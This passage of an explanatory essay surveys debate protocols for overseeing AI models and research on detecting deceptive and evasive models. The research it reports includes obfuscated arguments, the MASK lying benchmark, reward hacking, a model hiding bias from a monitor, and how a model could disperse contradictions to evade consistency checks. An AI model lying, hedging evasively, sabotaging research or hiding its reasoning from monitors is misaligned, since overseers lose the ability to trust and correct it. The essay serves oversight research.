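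Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 20 switches are on, and the judge begins with no idea how any of them is set. Odd and even remain equally likely to the judge until it has seen all 20 switches. A debater who answers 50% can use its turns to reveal irrelevant facts, so if each debater can reveal at most 19 facts, the honest one can't show the judge every switch. The judge's credence then stays at 50%, which matches the noncommittal answer exactly and is 50 percentage points away from the true one. Kovařík and Carey prove that 50% is the only optimal answer in such cases. If each debater can reveal 20 facts, an answer of 50% loses because the honest debater can show the judge every switch without help.

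The result changes if the judge expects nearly every switch to be off. After each revelation, the judge assumes that no more switches are on and becomes confident of the answer this implies. If all of them are on, the judge swings back and forth between confidence in "odd" and confidence in "even", so whoever speaks last has a large advantage. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating heavy dependence on speaking order as a warning sign that a debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

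Both failures depend on restricting debaters to single facts, and Kovařík and Carey think that high-level claims and commitments are critical to the success of debate. If such claims were allowed, an honest debater could say whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even in each half of the row, then ask the opponent which half it disputes. As in the halving argument, the dispute narrows to a single switch after at most five rounds, and the judge can check that switch. An opponent who answered 50% would have to dispute a definite claim or concede.

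### Errors that neither debater can find

Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any question that a computer could answer with limited memory, however long the computation took. Barnes and Christiano's group showed that cross-examination extends this to some questions whose proofs are exponentially long. But both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error in a false argument.

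Barnes and Christiano found that in real debates, a dishonest debater could frequently make an "obfuscated argument", one with a fatal error that was very hard to locate even though both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. In one debate about water squirting from pipes, the honest side was fairly sure that an argument was wrong, since its conclusion would have allowed perpetual motion, but couldn't say which step had failed.

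They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes and was chosen to be hard to factor. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The honest debater says that the number has factors, and backs this up with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has none. In a slightly simplified version of the example, the dishonest debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a lower and an upper range and claims:

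- There is no factor in the lower range.
- There is no factor in the upper range.

Exactly one of these claims is false, because only one of the two primes is below the square root. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which claim to challenge, since a debater who reliably could would be able to factor the number by repeating the process. The honest debater can only say that there must be an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable.

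Suppose the debate lasts 20 rounds. In each round, the dishonest debater splits the range in two and the honest one chooses a half at random. There are then about a million possible final claims, only one of which is false, so in nearly every debate the judge would examine a true claim.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about the test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence of a sound argument in the first case than in the second. They were more worried by their physics questions because, as far as they could tell, every question they had been studying allowed obfuscated arguments without any such telltale feature.

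To the judge, an obfuscated argument looks very much like a long honest one. Both have many steps, and an error in any of a large number of them could invalidate the conclusion. One debater says that an error is unlikely, while the other says that there is probably one somewhere but can't point to it. The judge can rarely distinguish the two kinds of argument by checking a small sample of steps, because every step in the honest one is correct and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one.

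Length isn't a sign of dishonesty either. An expert may know something from long experience but need many steps to justify it to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had around 30 steps when it was less than half complete. To side with the honest debater on a single step, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of it, and Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably unreasonable to expect.

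Each small part of an obfuscated argument or a dispersed inconsistency can pass inspection, but the error is hard to find for different reasons. The contradiction in the shipments report appears only when someone considers all thirteen claims together, but it is then easy to see. In the argument about RSA-2048, one claim is false by itself, as a matter of arithmetic, but finding out which one takes a large amount of computation.

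The earlier countermeasures therefore don't work here. Halving requires true answers about the intermediate steps, which neither debater has. Cross-examination exposes shifting meanings, but the dishonest debater may use terms clearly and answer consistently. It also isn't hiding the location of the error, because neither debater knows where the error is.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could rely on an argument only if it was short enough for the debaters to find any error by searching, or so robust that its conclusion would be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong. If a robust argument's conclusion is wrong, random checks will find one of the wrong steps. Later protocols develop the idea of robustness.

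### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the honest opponent has to do. They first published their protocol in June 2025, and a later version corrected an error in the main theorem by redefining one of its conditions. One model, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the error and only has to say how likely each claim is. With the prover as Alice and the estimator as Bob, a debate runs as follows:

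1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into a few subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the question.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference and Bob loses them. If it differs in the other direction, Bob gains and she loses. If she said that his probability was about right, neither gains anything.
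5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it with more points at stake.
6. In the last round, a human judge's verdict takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Step 4 checks Bob, the critic, for consistency by comparing the probability he gave to a claim with the probabilities he gives to its parts.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with thirteen subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a credence of 12/13 while remaining certain that one of them is false. A dishonest speaker used the same hedge to avoid contradiction in the report on shipments, but here the honest side uses it. To make a large gain, Alice has to point to a probability that is badly wrong. She will most likely pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's probability is off by only 1/13. When neither side can locate the flaw, these rules therefore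 put Alice at a disadvantage, whereas the older rules did that to the honest debater.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works more generally. For any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth on average, and he needs only moderately more computation than she does when q, the number of subclaims she makes at a time, is small. The result isn't useful for large q because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is about 550 billion for thirteen subclaims. The proof builds Bob with a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because it requires the true answers, so ordinary training would have to find him in some other way.

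A dishonest Bob could abuse his freedom to hedge. Suppose Alice supports a true conclusion with 100 true subclaims that must all hold. Bob gives each subclaim a 99% chance and the conclusion a 0% chance. These probabilities are coherent, and each subclaim's probability is wrong by only one percentage point, so Alice has almost nothing to expose.

To prevent this, the protocol requires honest arguments to be stable. Suppose the answer to each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of differing from the truth. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are related, the probability that they change the conclusion is at most:

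ρ × ε

In the argument with 100 subclaims, a 1% chance of error in each can change the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 100. A lower ρ means a sturdier argument. If two thirds of a large number of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of the studies find this, ρ is 4, because each study would need a 25% chance of being wrong before the errors could overturn the majority with certainty.

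An honest Alice needs a stable argument to be sure of winning, but an honest Bob can defeat false arguments whether they are stable or not. If a question has no stable argument, the protocol may therefore reject a true answer, but it shouldn't accept a false one. The guarantee against false answers holds on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice.

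### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives Bob a simpler job and obtains a stronger guarantee. Alice again breaks a claim into subclaims, but now she also states whether each is true. Both sides have agreed beforehand on a rule, such as a majority vote, for how her answers determine the conclusion. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with some more likely to be picked than others, and the debate continues about that one. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last subclaim.

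Suppose Alice argues that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the published papers on a subject support it, and she names two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the majority claim is false, at most half of the papers support the assumption, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she named. If Bob checks one of the named papers at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a false statement. With eleven independent picks, the chance is at least about 96%.

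But suppose she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. If she is wrong about even one of the 50, the majority claim is false, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Li and colleagues let him reject the argument instead.

They measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A group of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. If she says that 66 of 99 papers support the assumption, any 17 of those papers form a sensitive block, because without them only 49 would be left. To find the fractional block sensitivity, give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more, so that for every subclaim the blocks containing it have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible value of:

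Σ w(B)

To decide what to check, Bob gives every subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1 and the overall total is as small as possible. This minimum total equals the fractional block sensitivity. For the 66 papers, he gives each a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or just under 4. He then picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to their weights.

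If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. That block has weight at least 1, so if the total weight is ρ, Bob picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ. Bob only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the answers, not which ones are wrong. Fractional block sensitivity is the same as stability in prover-estimator debate, so the two protocols can handle the same arguments.

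The advantage grows when each subclaim needs its own argument. The table shows the results for four kinds of argument, and for debates in which every argument at three successive levels is of the same kind.

| What Alice says | Sensitivity | Chance that one pick finds a wrong answer, at worst | Same chance after three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the papers support a majority claim | 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 64 |
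| All 12 monthly claims about shipments are true | 12 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,728 |
| 50 of 99 papers support a majority claim | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 papers support a claim that needs every one | 99 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

If each claim splits into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, there are 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. If the sensitivity is 4 at every level, a debate catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 191 times raises that probability to at least 95%. That is a lot of debates for one question, but far fewer than the number of claims to check otherwise.

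Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels and the questions at the bottom are all different. A checker that is right with a probability of at least 1 − δ must then ask at least this many questions:

(1 − 2δ)ρᵈ

For a checker that is right 95% of the time, with a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, this comes to 58 questions. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and an honest Bob helps. Improving on it would require a further assumption about human judgment.

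The new protocol has two theoretical advantages over prover-estimator debate. It protects against a false answer to each individual question if Bob follows the rules and the debaters repeat the debate often enough, whereas the older guarantee held only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

### The price of robustness

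Only fragile arguments support some true conclusions. A mathematical proof may fail if any step fails, and a close vote can depend on one ballot. Alice may know that such a conclusion is true but have no acceptable way to defend it. Under either protocol, an overseer can't supervise her answers to questions like these.

Li and colleagues reply that an argument deserves suspicion if it depends heavily on individual pieces of evidence and relies on fuzzy human judgment at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say much the same. They seem to be right about reviews of evidence. A reader who misjudges one paper in fifty will make about one mistake, on average, across the 50 papers in the example, and one mistake is enough to reverse the conclusion.

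Their reply is less reassuring for some of the questions an overseer would most like to ask a model that might be dishonest. "This program has no back door" is true only if no part of the program contains one. "Every statement in this report is true" has the same structure, and so does the claim that none of the thirteen statements about shipments is false. Such conclusions are sensitive because a single exception, such as one lie among many true statements, makes them false.

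Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest possible ways around this. A model defending its code could supply overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. In mathematics, models could be asked for proofs that a computer can check, with debate used only for less precise claims. It isn't clear how many important questions have an argument that still holds when one part of it fails.

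### The safety case and the experiments

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The argument has four parts: the agent has become good at debate, success at debate requires it to be mostly honest, continued training keeps it honest during deployment, and the setting can tolerate occasional errors.

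Obfuscated arguments could undermine the second part. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate to handle them, though that protocol was unpublished when they wrote. They list stability as an assumption and leave the space for evidence blank. They also note that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, doesn't penalize a debater for defining a term differently in different subclaims. The trick with the primes could therefore work again. They hope a future protocol will combine the two methods. The protocol of Li and colleagues doesn't obviously help, because it too assumes that every subclaim has one correct answer. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

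No published experiment appears to have trained models with cross-examination, prover-estimator debate or the sensitivity protocol. Researchers have tested simpler debates. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose an answer to a coding or logic problem and another agree or disagree with it, without training either to debate. This helped a weaker judge in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic's response. Elasky and colleagues say they aren't testing the full safety case.

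In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to debate by both solving mathematics problems and criticizing solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained about as reliable as before, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers.

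Debaters can also learn to exploit the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) mentions another experiment in which training improved mathematical accuracy but also taught the debaters to do this. In early tests by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting objections to 150 words, but they acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from explaining itself clearly. The human debaters had trouble with ambiguity partly because their statements had to be short, so word limits could make cross-examination more necessary.

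## Whether deceptive models and people become evasive

These countermeasures are meant for models that hedge or spread a contradiction over many claims. There is some evidence that deceptive models hedge more than honest ones, but it comes from a model that had permission to deceive. No published case appears to show a model spreading out a contradiction on purpose.

### An interrogation game

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that visitors played at an Italian science festival. The player questions two AI agents about an incident, such as an offensive message sent from the festival's email account, and then shuts down the one that seems guilty. Both agents run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and each has instructions to persuade the player to shut down the other. One must answer truthfully, while the other may deceive but doesn't have to. The player can ask each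 agent up to four questions, and neither agent sees the other's answers.

Players finished 415 games and identified the deceiver in 56.6% of them, hardly better than guessing. Yet the two agents answered differently. The deceiver used a hedging word, such as the Italian for "perhaps" or "probably," in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the honest agent. It asked the player three times as many questions back, and its answers were about 6% shorter. A simple classifier that compared the two agents on features like these identified the deceiver 75.6% of the time. The number of questions was the most useful feature. Choosing the agent that used fewer words would have identified the deceiver in 60.8% of games.

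In 64.8% of games, players tried something like a consistency check by asking both agents much the same questions, but this made no significant difference to their success. Players who asked about specific facts, such as timestamps, were right in 52.8% of games, compared with 59.5% for those who didn't. Players who accused an agent directly also did worse, perhaps because the accusation gave the agent a chance to deny everything convincingly. This is only weak evidence against contradiction checks, because four questions are very few and because asking two agents the same question compares two stories, while a consistency check would look for a contradiction within one.

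The difference in hedging is real but small. An answer containing a hedge would have come from the deceiver about 64% of the time, and 70% of the deceiver's answers contained no hedge. The classifier also had help that an overseer would rarely have, because it could compare each deceiver with an honest agent in the same situation and only had to pick which of the two was deceptive.

The experiment used one model, GPT-4.1, in three invented stories with short conversations in Italian. In some of the stories, the honest agents also had secrets. One had suffered an embarrassing shutdown that it would admit to only under pressure, which could have made it more evasive than an honest agent would normally be. The deceiver's role came from a prompt, so GPT-4.1 may have hedged because it had learned from fiction how guilty suspects talk.

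### Lying and evading under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had a reason to lie but hadn't necessarily been told to. It contains 1,500 examples, each built around a factual claim. The researchers first establish what the model believes by asking about the claim three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two related questions. The model counts as having a belief only if its answers agree, so the benchmark begins with a small consistency check.

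In a separate conversation, they then put the model under pressure, for example by having it write a press statement for which the truth would be inconvenient. A judging program decides which answer, if any, the model's reply commits it to. If the answer contradicts the model's belief, it counts as a lie. A noncommittal reply such as "some people say" counts as evasive. The model's honesty score is:

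1 − P(lie)

Evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief don't lower this score, so a model that refused to answer anything would get 100%.

In the original tests, lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues report that no model in their main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have been evasive or had no clear belief in at least 27% of cases. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard based on 500 unpublished examples, puts the combined rate of evasive replies and missing beliefs at about 25% to 35% across models.

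In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader suggested leaving out evasive answers and measuring honesty only among definite ones. This would have lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 73.4% to 63%. A member of the MASK team defended the official method, arguing that a model that always evades never states a falsehood, but acknowledged that the benchmark also counts lies of omission as evasion, even though they can mislead people.

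It would be useful to know how much of that 25% to 35% is evasion and how much is missing beliefs. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) helps a little, because it gives two scores for each of several models. One includes every case, and the other leaves out those where the model's belief is unclear. The number of lies is the same in both, so the share of cases with a clear belief is:

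(1 − first score) / (1 − second score)

Llama 4 Maverick's scores of 53.5% and 49.8% give about 93%, which leaves 7% of cases with no clear belief. The same calculation gives 7% to 16% for the other models. These are rough estimates for a different set of models, but they suggest that a good part of the 25% to 35% was evasion.

MASK scores have risen a lot since then. The top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard was 96.3% in October 2026. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives a lie rate of only 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5, though xAI used a modified version of MASK that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. Progress has been uneven. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power lied more. *Replicating the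 MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes tests of seven newer models, most of which still fit that pattern, but two were much more honest than it would predict.

We can't tell from these scores how much of the improvement came from models telling the truth and how much came from models declining to answer. If 25% to 35% of the top-scoring model's replies were still evasive or lacked a clear belief, it would have told the truth in 61% to 71% of cases. Evasion under this kind of pressure also isn't a clear sign of dishonesty, since a model that won't give a straight answer in a press statement may be refusing to lie for its user while trying not to embarrass them.

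Some of the newest lapses in honesty are definite falsehoods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a lower MASK score than other recent Claude models received. The model had become more likely to follow instructions to write, for example, that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, it identified the claim as false but called the request "low-harm."

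MASK also doesn't measure how well a model can deceive. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares twelve models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a game of deception. The more honest models won slightly less often, but with so few models the correlation of −0.16 could easily be due to chance.

### Confident lies

A deceptive answer can sound confident. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models rate how likely each of their answers was to be true and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. The paper calls the second rating "commitment," but it measures firmness, so even a vague claim could in principle score highly.

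When the models followed instructions to give false answers, they rated the chance that those answers were true at 5% to 12% on average, but their average firmness ratings were 21% to 52%. When the instructions also asked for the highest confidence the model could justify, one model's firmness on one set of questions rose from 44% to 85%, while its rating of the chance that its answers were true stayed below 10%.

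Some tests put models in situations that encouraged deception without asking for it. A monitoring program then read the models' reasoning and labeled each answer deceptive or not. With a neutral prompt, deceptive answers from two of the models got belief ratings 22 to 49 percentage points below those of other answers, but firmness ratings only 2 to 18 points lower. These models were therefore slightly less firm when deceiving, but much less so than the drop in their belief ratings would justify.

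When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt without seeing the ratings, they said they would be more likely to follow the firmer one in 78% of cases. Training can also make a model's deceptive answers firmer. After one of the models learned to prefer unethical choices, the share of its deceptive answers with very high firmness rose from 5% to 40% on one benchmark and from 8% to 37% on another, even though the training examples contained no confidence ratings.

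These models gave false answers and, in the same reply, reported that the answers were probably false. A model that was really trying to deceive its overseer would presumably inflate both ratings. Other researchers had trained models to answer falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Some of those models did report high belief in their false answers, averaging 84% and 87% in two cases. Asad and colleagues think the models with triggers behaved as though they believed what they said.

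The deceiver in the interrogation game expected more questions, but these models mostly had to give only one answer. Perhaps models become more evasive when they expect follow-up questions, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to show this.

### Keeping a story straight

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, tested whether models could maintain a lie. They told several models to deceive the user consistently and gave them 600 questions on trivia, translation and arithmetic. If a model's first answer was deceptive, they gave it an unrelated writing task and then asked a question related to the first. In the arithmetic and translation tasks, the new question built on the false answer, so the model had to work out what would follow if its lie were true.

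The models varied widely. With the instruction in its system prompt, OpenAI's o1 deceived in 70.5% of its first answers. It then deceived in 91.1% of the follow-ups, and 75.4% of those later deceptions were consistent with the original lie. Together, the last two figures imply that o1 followed about 69% of its original lies with a consistent deception. For GPT-4o, up to 87.6% of later deceptions were consistent with the earlier ones.

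Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B were much worse at keeping up a lie. They lied readily at first but lied again in at most 8.5% of the follow-ups, and those second lies often failed to match the first. At most about 5% of their lies remained consistent. If their other follow-up answers were definite, one extra question would have exposed nearly all of the remaining lies.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's would probably do better. The test also involved only two answers at a time, so even a model with a perfect score might be unable to keep a long story consistent. But the better results are a reason not to rely on one or two obvious follow-up questions.

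### How people lie

Psychologists have found that liars can be at least as consistent as truthful people. Starting in the late 1990s, Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall studied suspects describing the same event in several interviews. They proposed that liars try to repeat what they said before, while truthful people reconstruct the event from memory each time and so add, drop or change details. Their experiments gave little support to the common belief that changes in detail are a sign of lying, although observers often relied on consistency to judge the suspects.

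Unexpected questions expose liars better than expected ones. In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Vrij, Granhag and others had pairs of people either eat lunch together at a restaurant or pretend that they had. Interviewers then questioned each person separately. The liars' answers matched well on the questions they had expected, but less well when an interviewer asked about the layout of the restaurant or told them to draw it. The researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of the participants as liars or truth tellers by how well each pair agreed on the unexpected questions.

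People can also lie while saying little that anyone could check. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher argued in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (2014) that liars face a dilemma, because details make a story more believable but also give an investigator something to check. They found that liars tended to supply details that nobody could verify, such as a private thought, and fewer that someone could, such as a phone call or a card payment. A count of hedging words would miss this kind of evasion, because each sentence can be definite.

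Admitting ignorance is a poor sign of lying in people. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined the results of many earlier studies. Liars gave fewer details on average, but truthful people were more likely to say they couldn't remember something or to correct themselves without prompting. Many of the other behaviors examined had little or no connection with lying.

These findings may not carry over to AI models. A model that can see the whole conversation doesn't need to remember what it said, so it can repeat an earlier answer word for word whether it is honest or not. It can't do this if an overseer asks the questions in separate sessions. The restaurant experiment seems the most relevant, because it depended on questions that the liars hadn't prepared for and couldn't discuss with each other.

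### Whether a model could disperse an inconsistency on purpose

A deceptive model has no obvious reason to spread an inconsistency across many claims. If it could keep every small group of its claims consistent, it could usually make its whole story consistent, which would be harder to detect, unless the overseer already knows something that rules out every coherent version of the lie.

Suppose a permit requires each shipment to weigh less than 90 tonnes, and the overseer knows that the year's twelve shipments weighed 1,100 tonnes in total. At least one shipment must have broken the rule, so a model that says all twelve complied contradicts the known total. If eleven shipments weighed 89 tonnes and the August one weighed 121, the model has to lie only about August. The contradiction still involves thirteen claims, one about each shipment and one about the total, even though the model did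 nothing to spread it. The number of claims in a contradiction depends partly on how the facts are connected, so an overseer who finds a dispersed inconsistency learns very little about whether anyone planned it.

Keeping the contradiction dispersed during further questioning would take planning. The model would have to keep track of everything it had said and notice when answering a harmless-looking question would produce an intermediate conclusion. It would also have to avoid giving definite answers to such questions, because a full set of definite subtotals always reduces the contradiction to three claims. If the overseer questioned several copies of the model separately, the copies would all have to make the same choices without communicating.

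The models that Vaugrante and colleagues tested often failed at the far simpler task of making one lie agree with another. Current models are more capable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing secret side tasks without detection. But when Anthropic monitored the model's internal use, it found no long-term strategic deception. This is mildly reassuring at best, because a monitor that reads a few statements at a time would miss a dispersed inconsistency.

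Long honest reports contain inconsistencies too. A report can be inconsistent even if nobody has made a mistake, unlike the book in the preface paradox, which probably contains mistakes. Suppose each of the twelve shipments weighed 91.4 tonnes and the model rounds every figure to the nearest tonne. It reports 91 tonnes for each month and 1,097 for the year, but twelve times 91 is 1,092. Taken literally, these thirteen claims form a minimal contradictory set, like the claims in the dishonest report.

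An overseer who knows the figures were rounded can dismiss this contradiction, because rounding thirteen figures to the nearest tonne can produce a gap of up to 6.5 tonnes. The dishonest report was off by more than 20 tonnes. Other honest inconsistencies are harder to dismiss. A model may combine sources that used different definitions, or answer related questions separately without comparing its answers, as GPT-4o did in the tests by Song and colleagues.

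### Strategy or habit

Even if an overseer found that a model hedges more when it has something to hide, it would be hard to call the hedging strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. As Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, that label requires claims about what the model believes and is trying to do, and researchers disagree about how to establish either.

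Much deceptive behavior in nature involves no strategy. A stick insect fools predators with its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. Smith and colleagues also give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that it is misleading its owner, or may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. One clue would be whether it gives up when the owner is clearly skeptical.

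They see the same ambiguity in an experiment by Farquhar and others, in which training rewarded a model for favoring loan applicants of certain nationalities. A monitor penalized the model for mentioning nationality in its summaries, and the model learned to describe applicants from disfavored countries more critically. It might have been hiding information on purpose, or it might have just picked up a habit of wording.

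Role-play is another problem. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent who knows that someone has breached a secure facility, and the president asks for a yes or no on whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention and announced that it would ignore the demand for a yes or no, but then said yes. This would count as a lie under MASK, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model thought it was deceiving anyone, since it wrote the scene like fiction. When they asked Gemini who would be likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. xAI addresses this sort of objection by not counting obvious role-play as lying.

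Ren and colleagues have some evidence in their favor. When they asked GPT-4o afterward, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases. This suggests the model could tell its statements were false. But it doesn't settle whether the model meant to mislead anyone, because an actor stepping out of character would also admit the lines weren't true.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. They think the prompt changed its belief. If so, Gemini could contradict itself across two conversations without lying in either, and a consistency check that compares answers from separate conversations wouldn't show whether a contradiction came from a lie or a change in belief.

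One way around the problem is to ignore intent and look only for statements the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues think this approach is promising but still requires knowing the model's beliefs. It also does little against evasion, because a reply that avoids the question may contain no false statement.

For now, a model's written reasoning is often the best evidence of what it is trying to do. Smith and colleagues note that the most sophisticated deception known at the time relied on written reasoning, though they add that researchers might not recognize deception that didn't rely on it. A model that planned to disperse an inconsistency would probably leave traces of the plan in its reasoning. But this evidence may become less reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling what its reasoning contained, and took this as weak evidence that the model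 may be harder to monitor.

Researchers could also use behavior to test whether a model hedges as a strategy or out of habit. They could vary whether the model expects anyone to compare its answers and whether it has anything to hide. If it hedged more only when both were true, habit would be a less plausible explanation. In the interrogation game, both agents always expected a detective to question them, so the results can't distinguish strategy from habit.

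## Counting evasion as evidence, and the cost to honest uncertainty

Hedged and evasive answers weaken a consistency check because they leave the overseer with little to compare. The overseer could respond by counting evasion as a result, without first determining whether it is strategic or habitual. American courts have two rules for evasive answers that suggest how this might work, one for perjury and one for the questions that the sides in a lawsuit must answer before trial.

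### Evasive witnesses

Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified at a bankruptcy hearing in 1966. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was also true, but Bronston had held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had drawn checks on it totaling more than $180,000.

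A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in Bronston v. United States (1973). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the perjury law covers statements a witness believes to be untrue, but not true statements that imply something false. In his view, the lawyer should have noticed that the answer was about the company and asked again about Bronston himself. Burger accepted that Bronston might have been trying to mislead the lawyer. But earnest witnesses also miss the point of questions, because they are nervous or have misunderstood, and Burger didn't want juries to guess which kind of witness they had.

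An overseer faces the same uncertainty about a model, and can ask another question even more easily than a lawyer can in court. Bronston's answer made a claim only about his company, so evidence of his personal Geneva account couldn't contradict it. If the lawyer had asked about personal accounts again, Bronston would have had to admit to the account, lie about it or visibly avoid the question a second time.

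Two of Burger's footnotes limit this reasoning. In one, he considers someone who entered a store 50 times and, when asked how often, says five. He doubts that this answer is even technically true, and points out that it would not prompt a lawyer to ask again. In the other, he notes that fraud law is stricter and can punish people for creating a false impression out of true statements. People who commit fraud choose what to present, whereas in court the lawyers largely decide what a witness talks about. A model that writes a report on its own also chooses what to present, so the stricter standard seems to suit it better than the one for witnesses.

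The second rule, Rule 37(a)(4) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, requires courts to treat an evasive or incomplete answer to the other side's questions in a civil lawsuit as a failure to answer. According to a chart from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the remedy is an order to answer, and the side that loses the dispute usually pays the legal fees. If a party doesn't respond at all, courts can impose much harsher penalties, including ones that decide the case. In a commentary on a 2024 ruling, Michael Berman explains that judges have disagreed about whether an evasive answer can lead to those penalties too.

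An overseer could borrow Rule 37 by reporting evasive answers separately, as missing. Suppose a model gives 12 definite answers that are all consistent and 8 evasive ones. A consistency check that skips evasive answers would give it a perfect score. Under the borrowed rule, the overseer would report 12 consistent answers and 8 missing ones, and would ask the 8 questions again before trusting the model. The overseer would need to recognize that an answer was evasive, but not know why the model gave it.

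### How well programs detect evasion

Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, describe a competition to build programs that detect evasion in interviews with US presidents. Human annotators had sorted about 3,400 answers into three levels of clarity, which divide into nine narrower labels:

- A clear reply gives the requested information explicitly.
- An ambivalent reply leaves room for more than one interpretation. It may be implicit, general or partial, or it may deflect or dodge the question.
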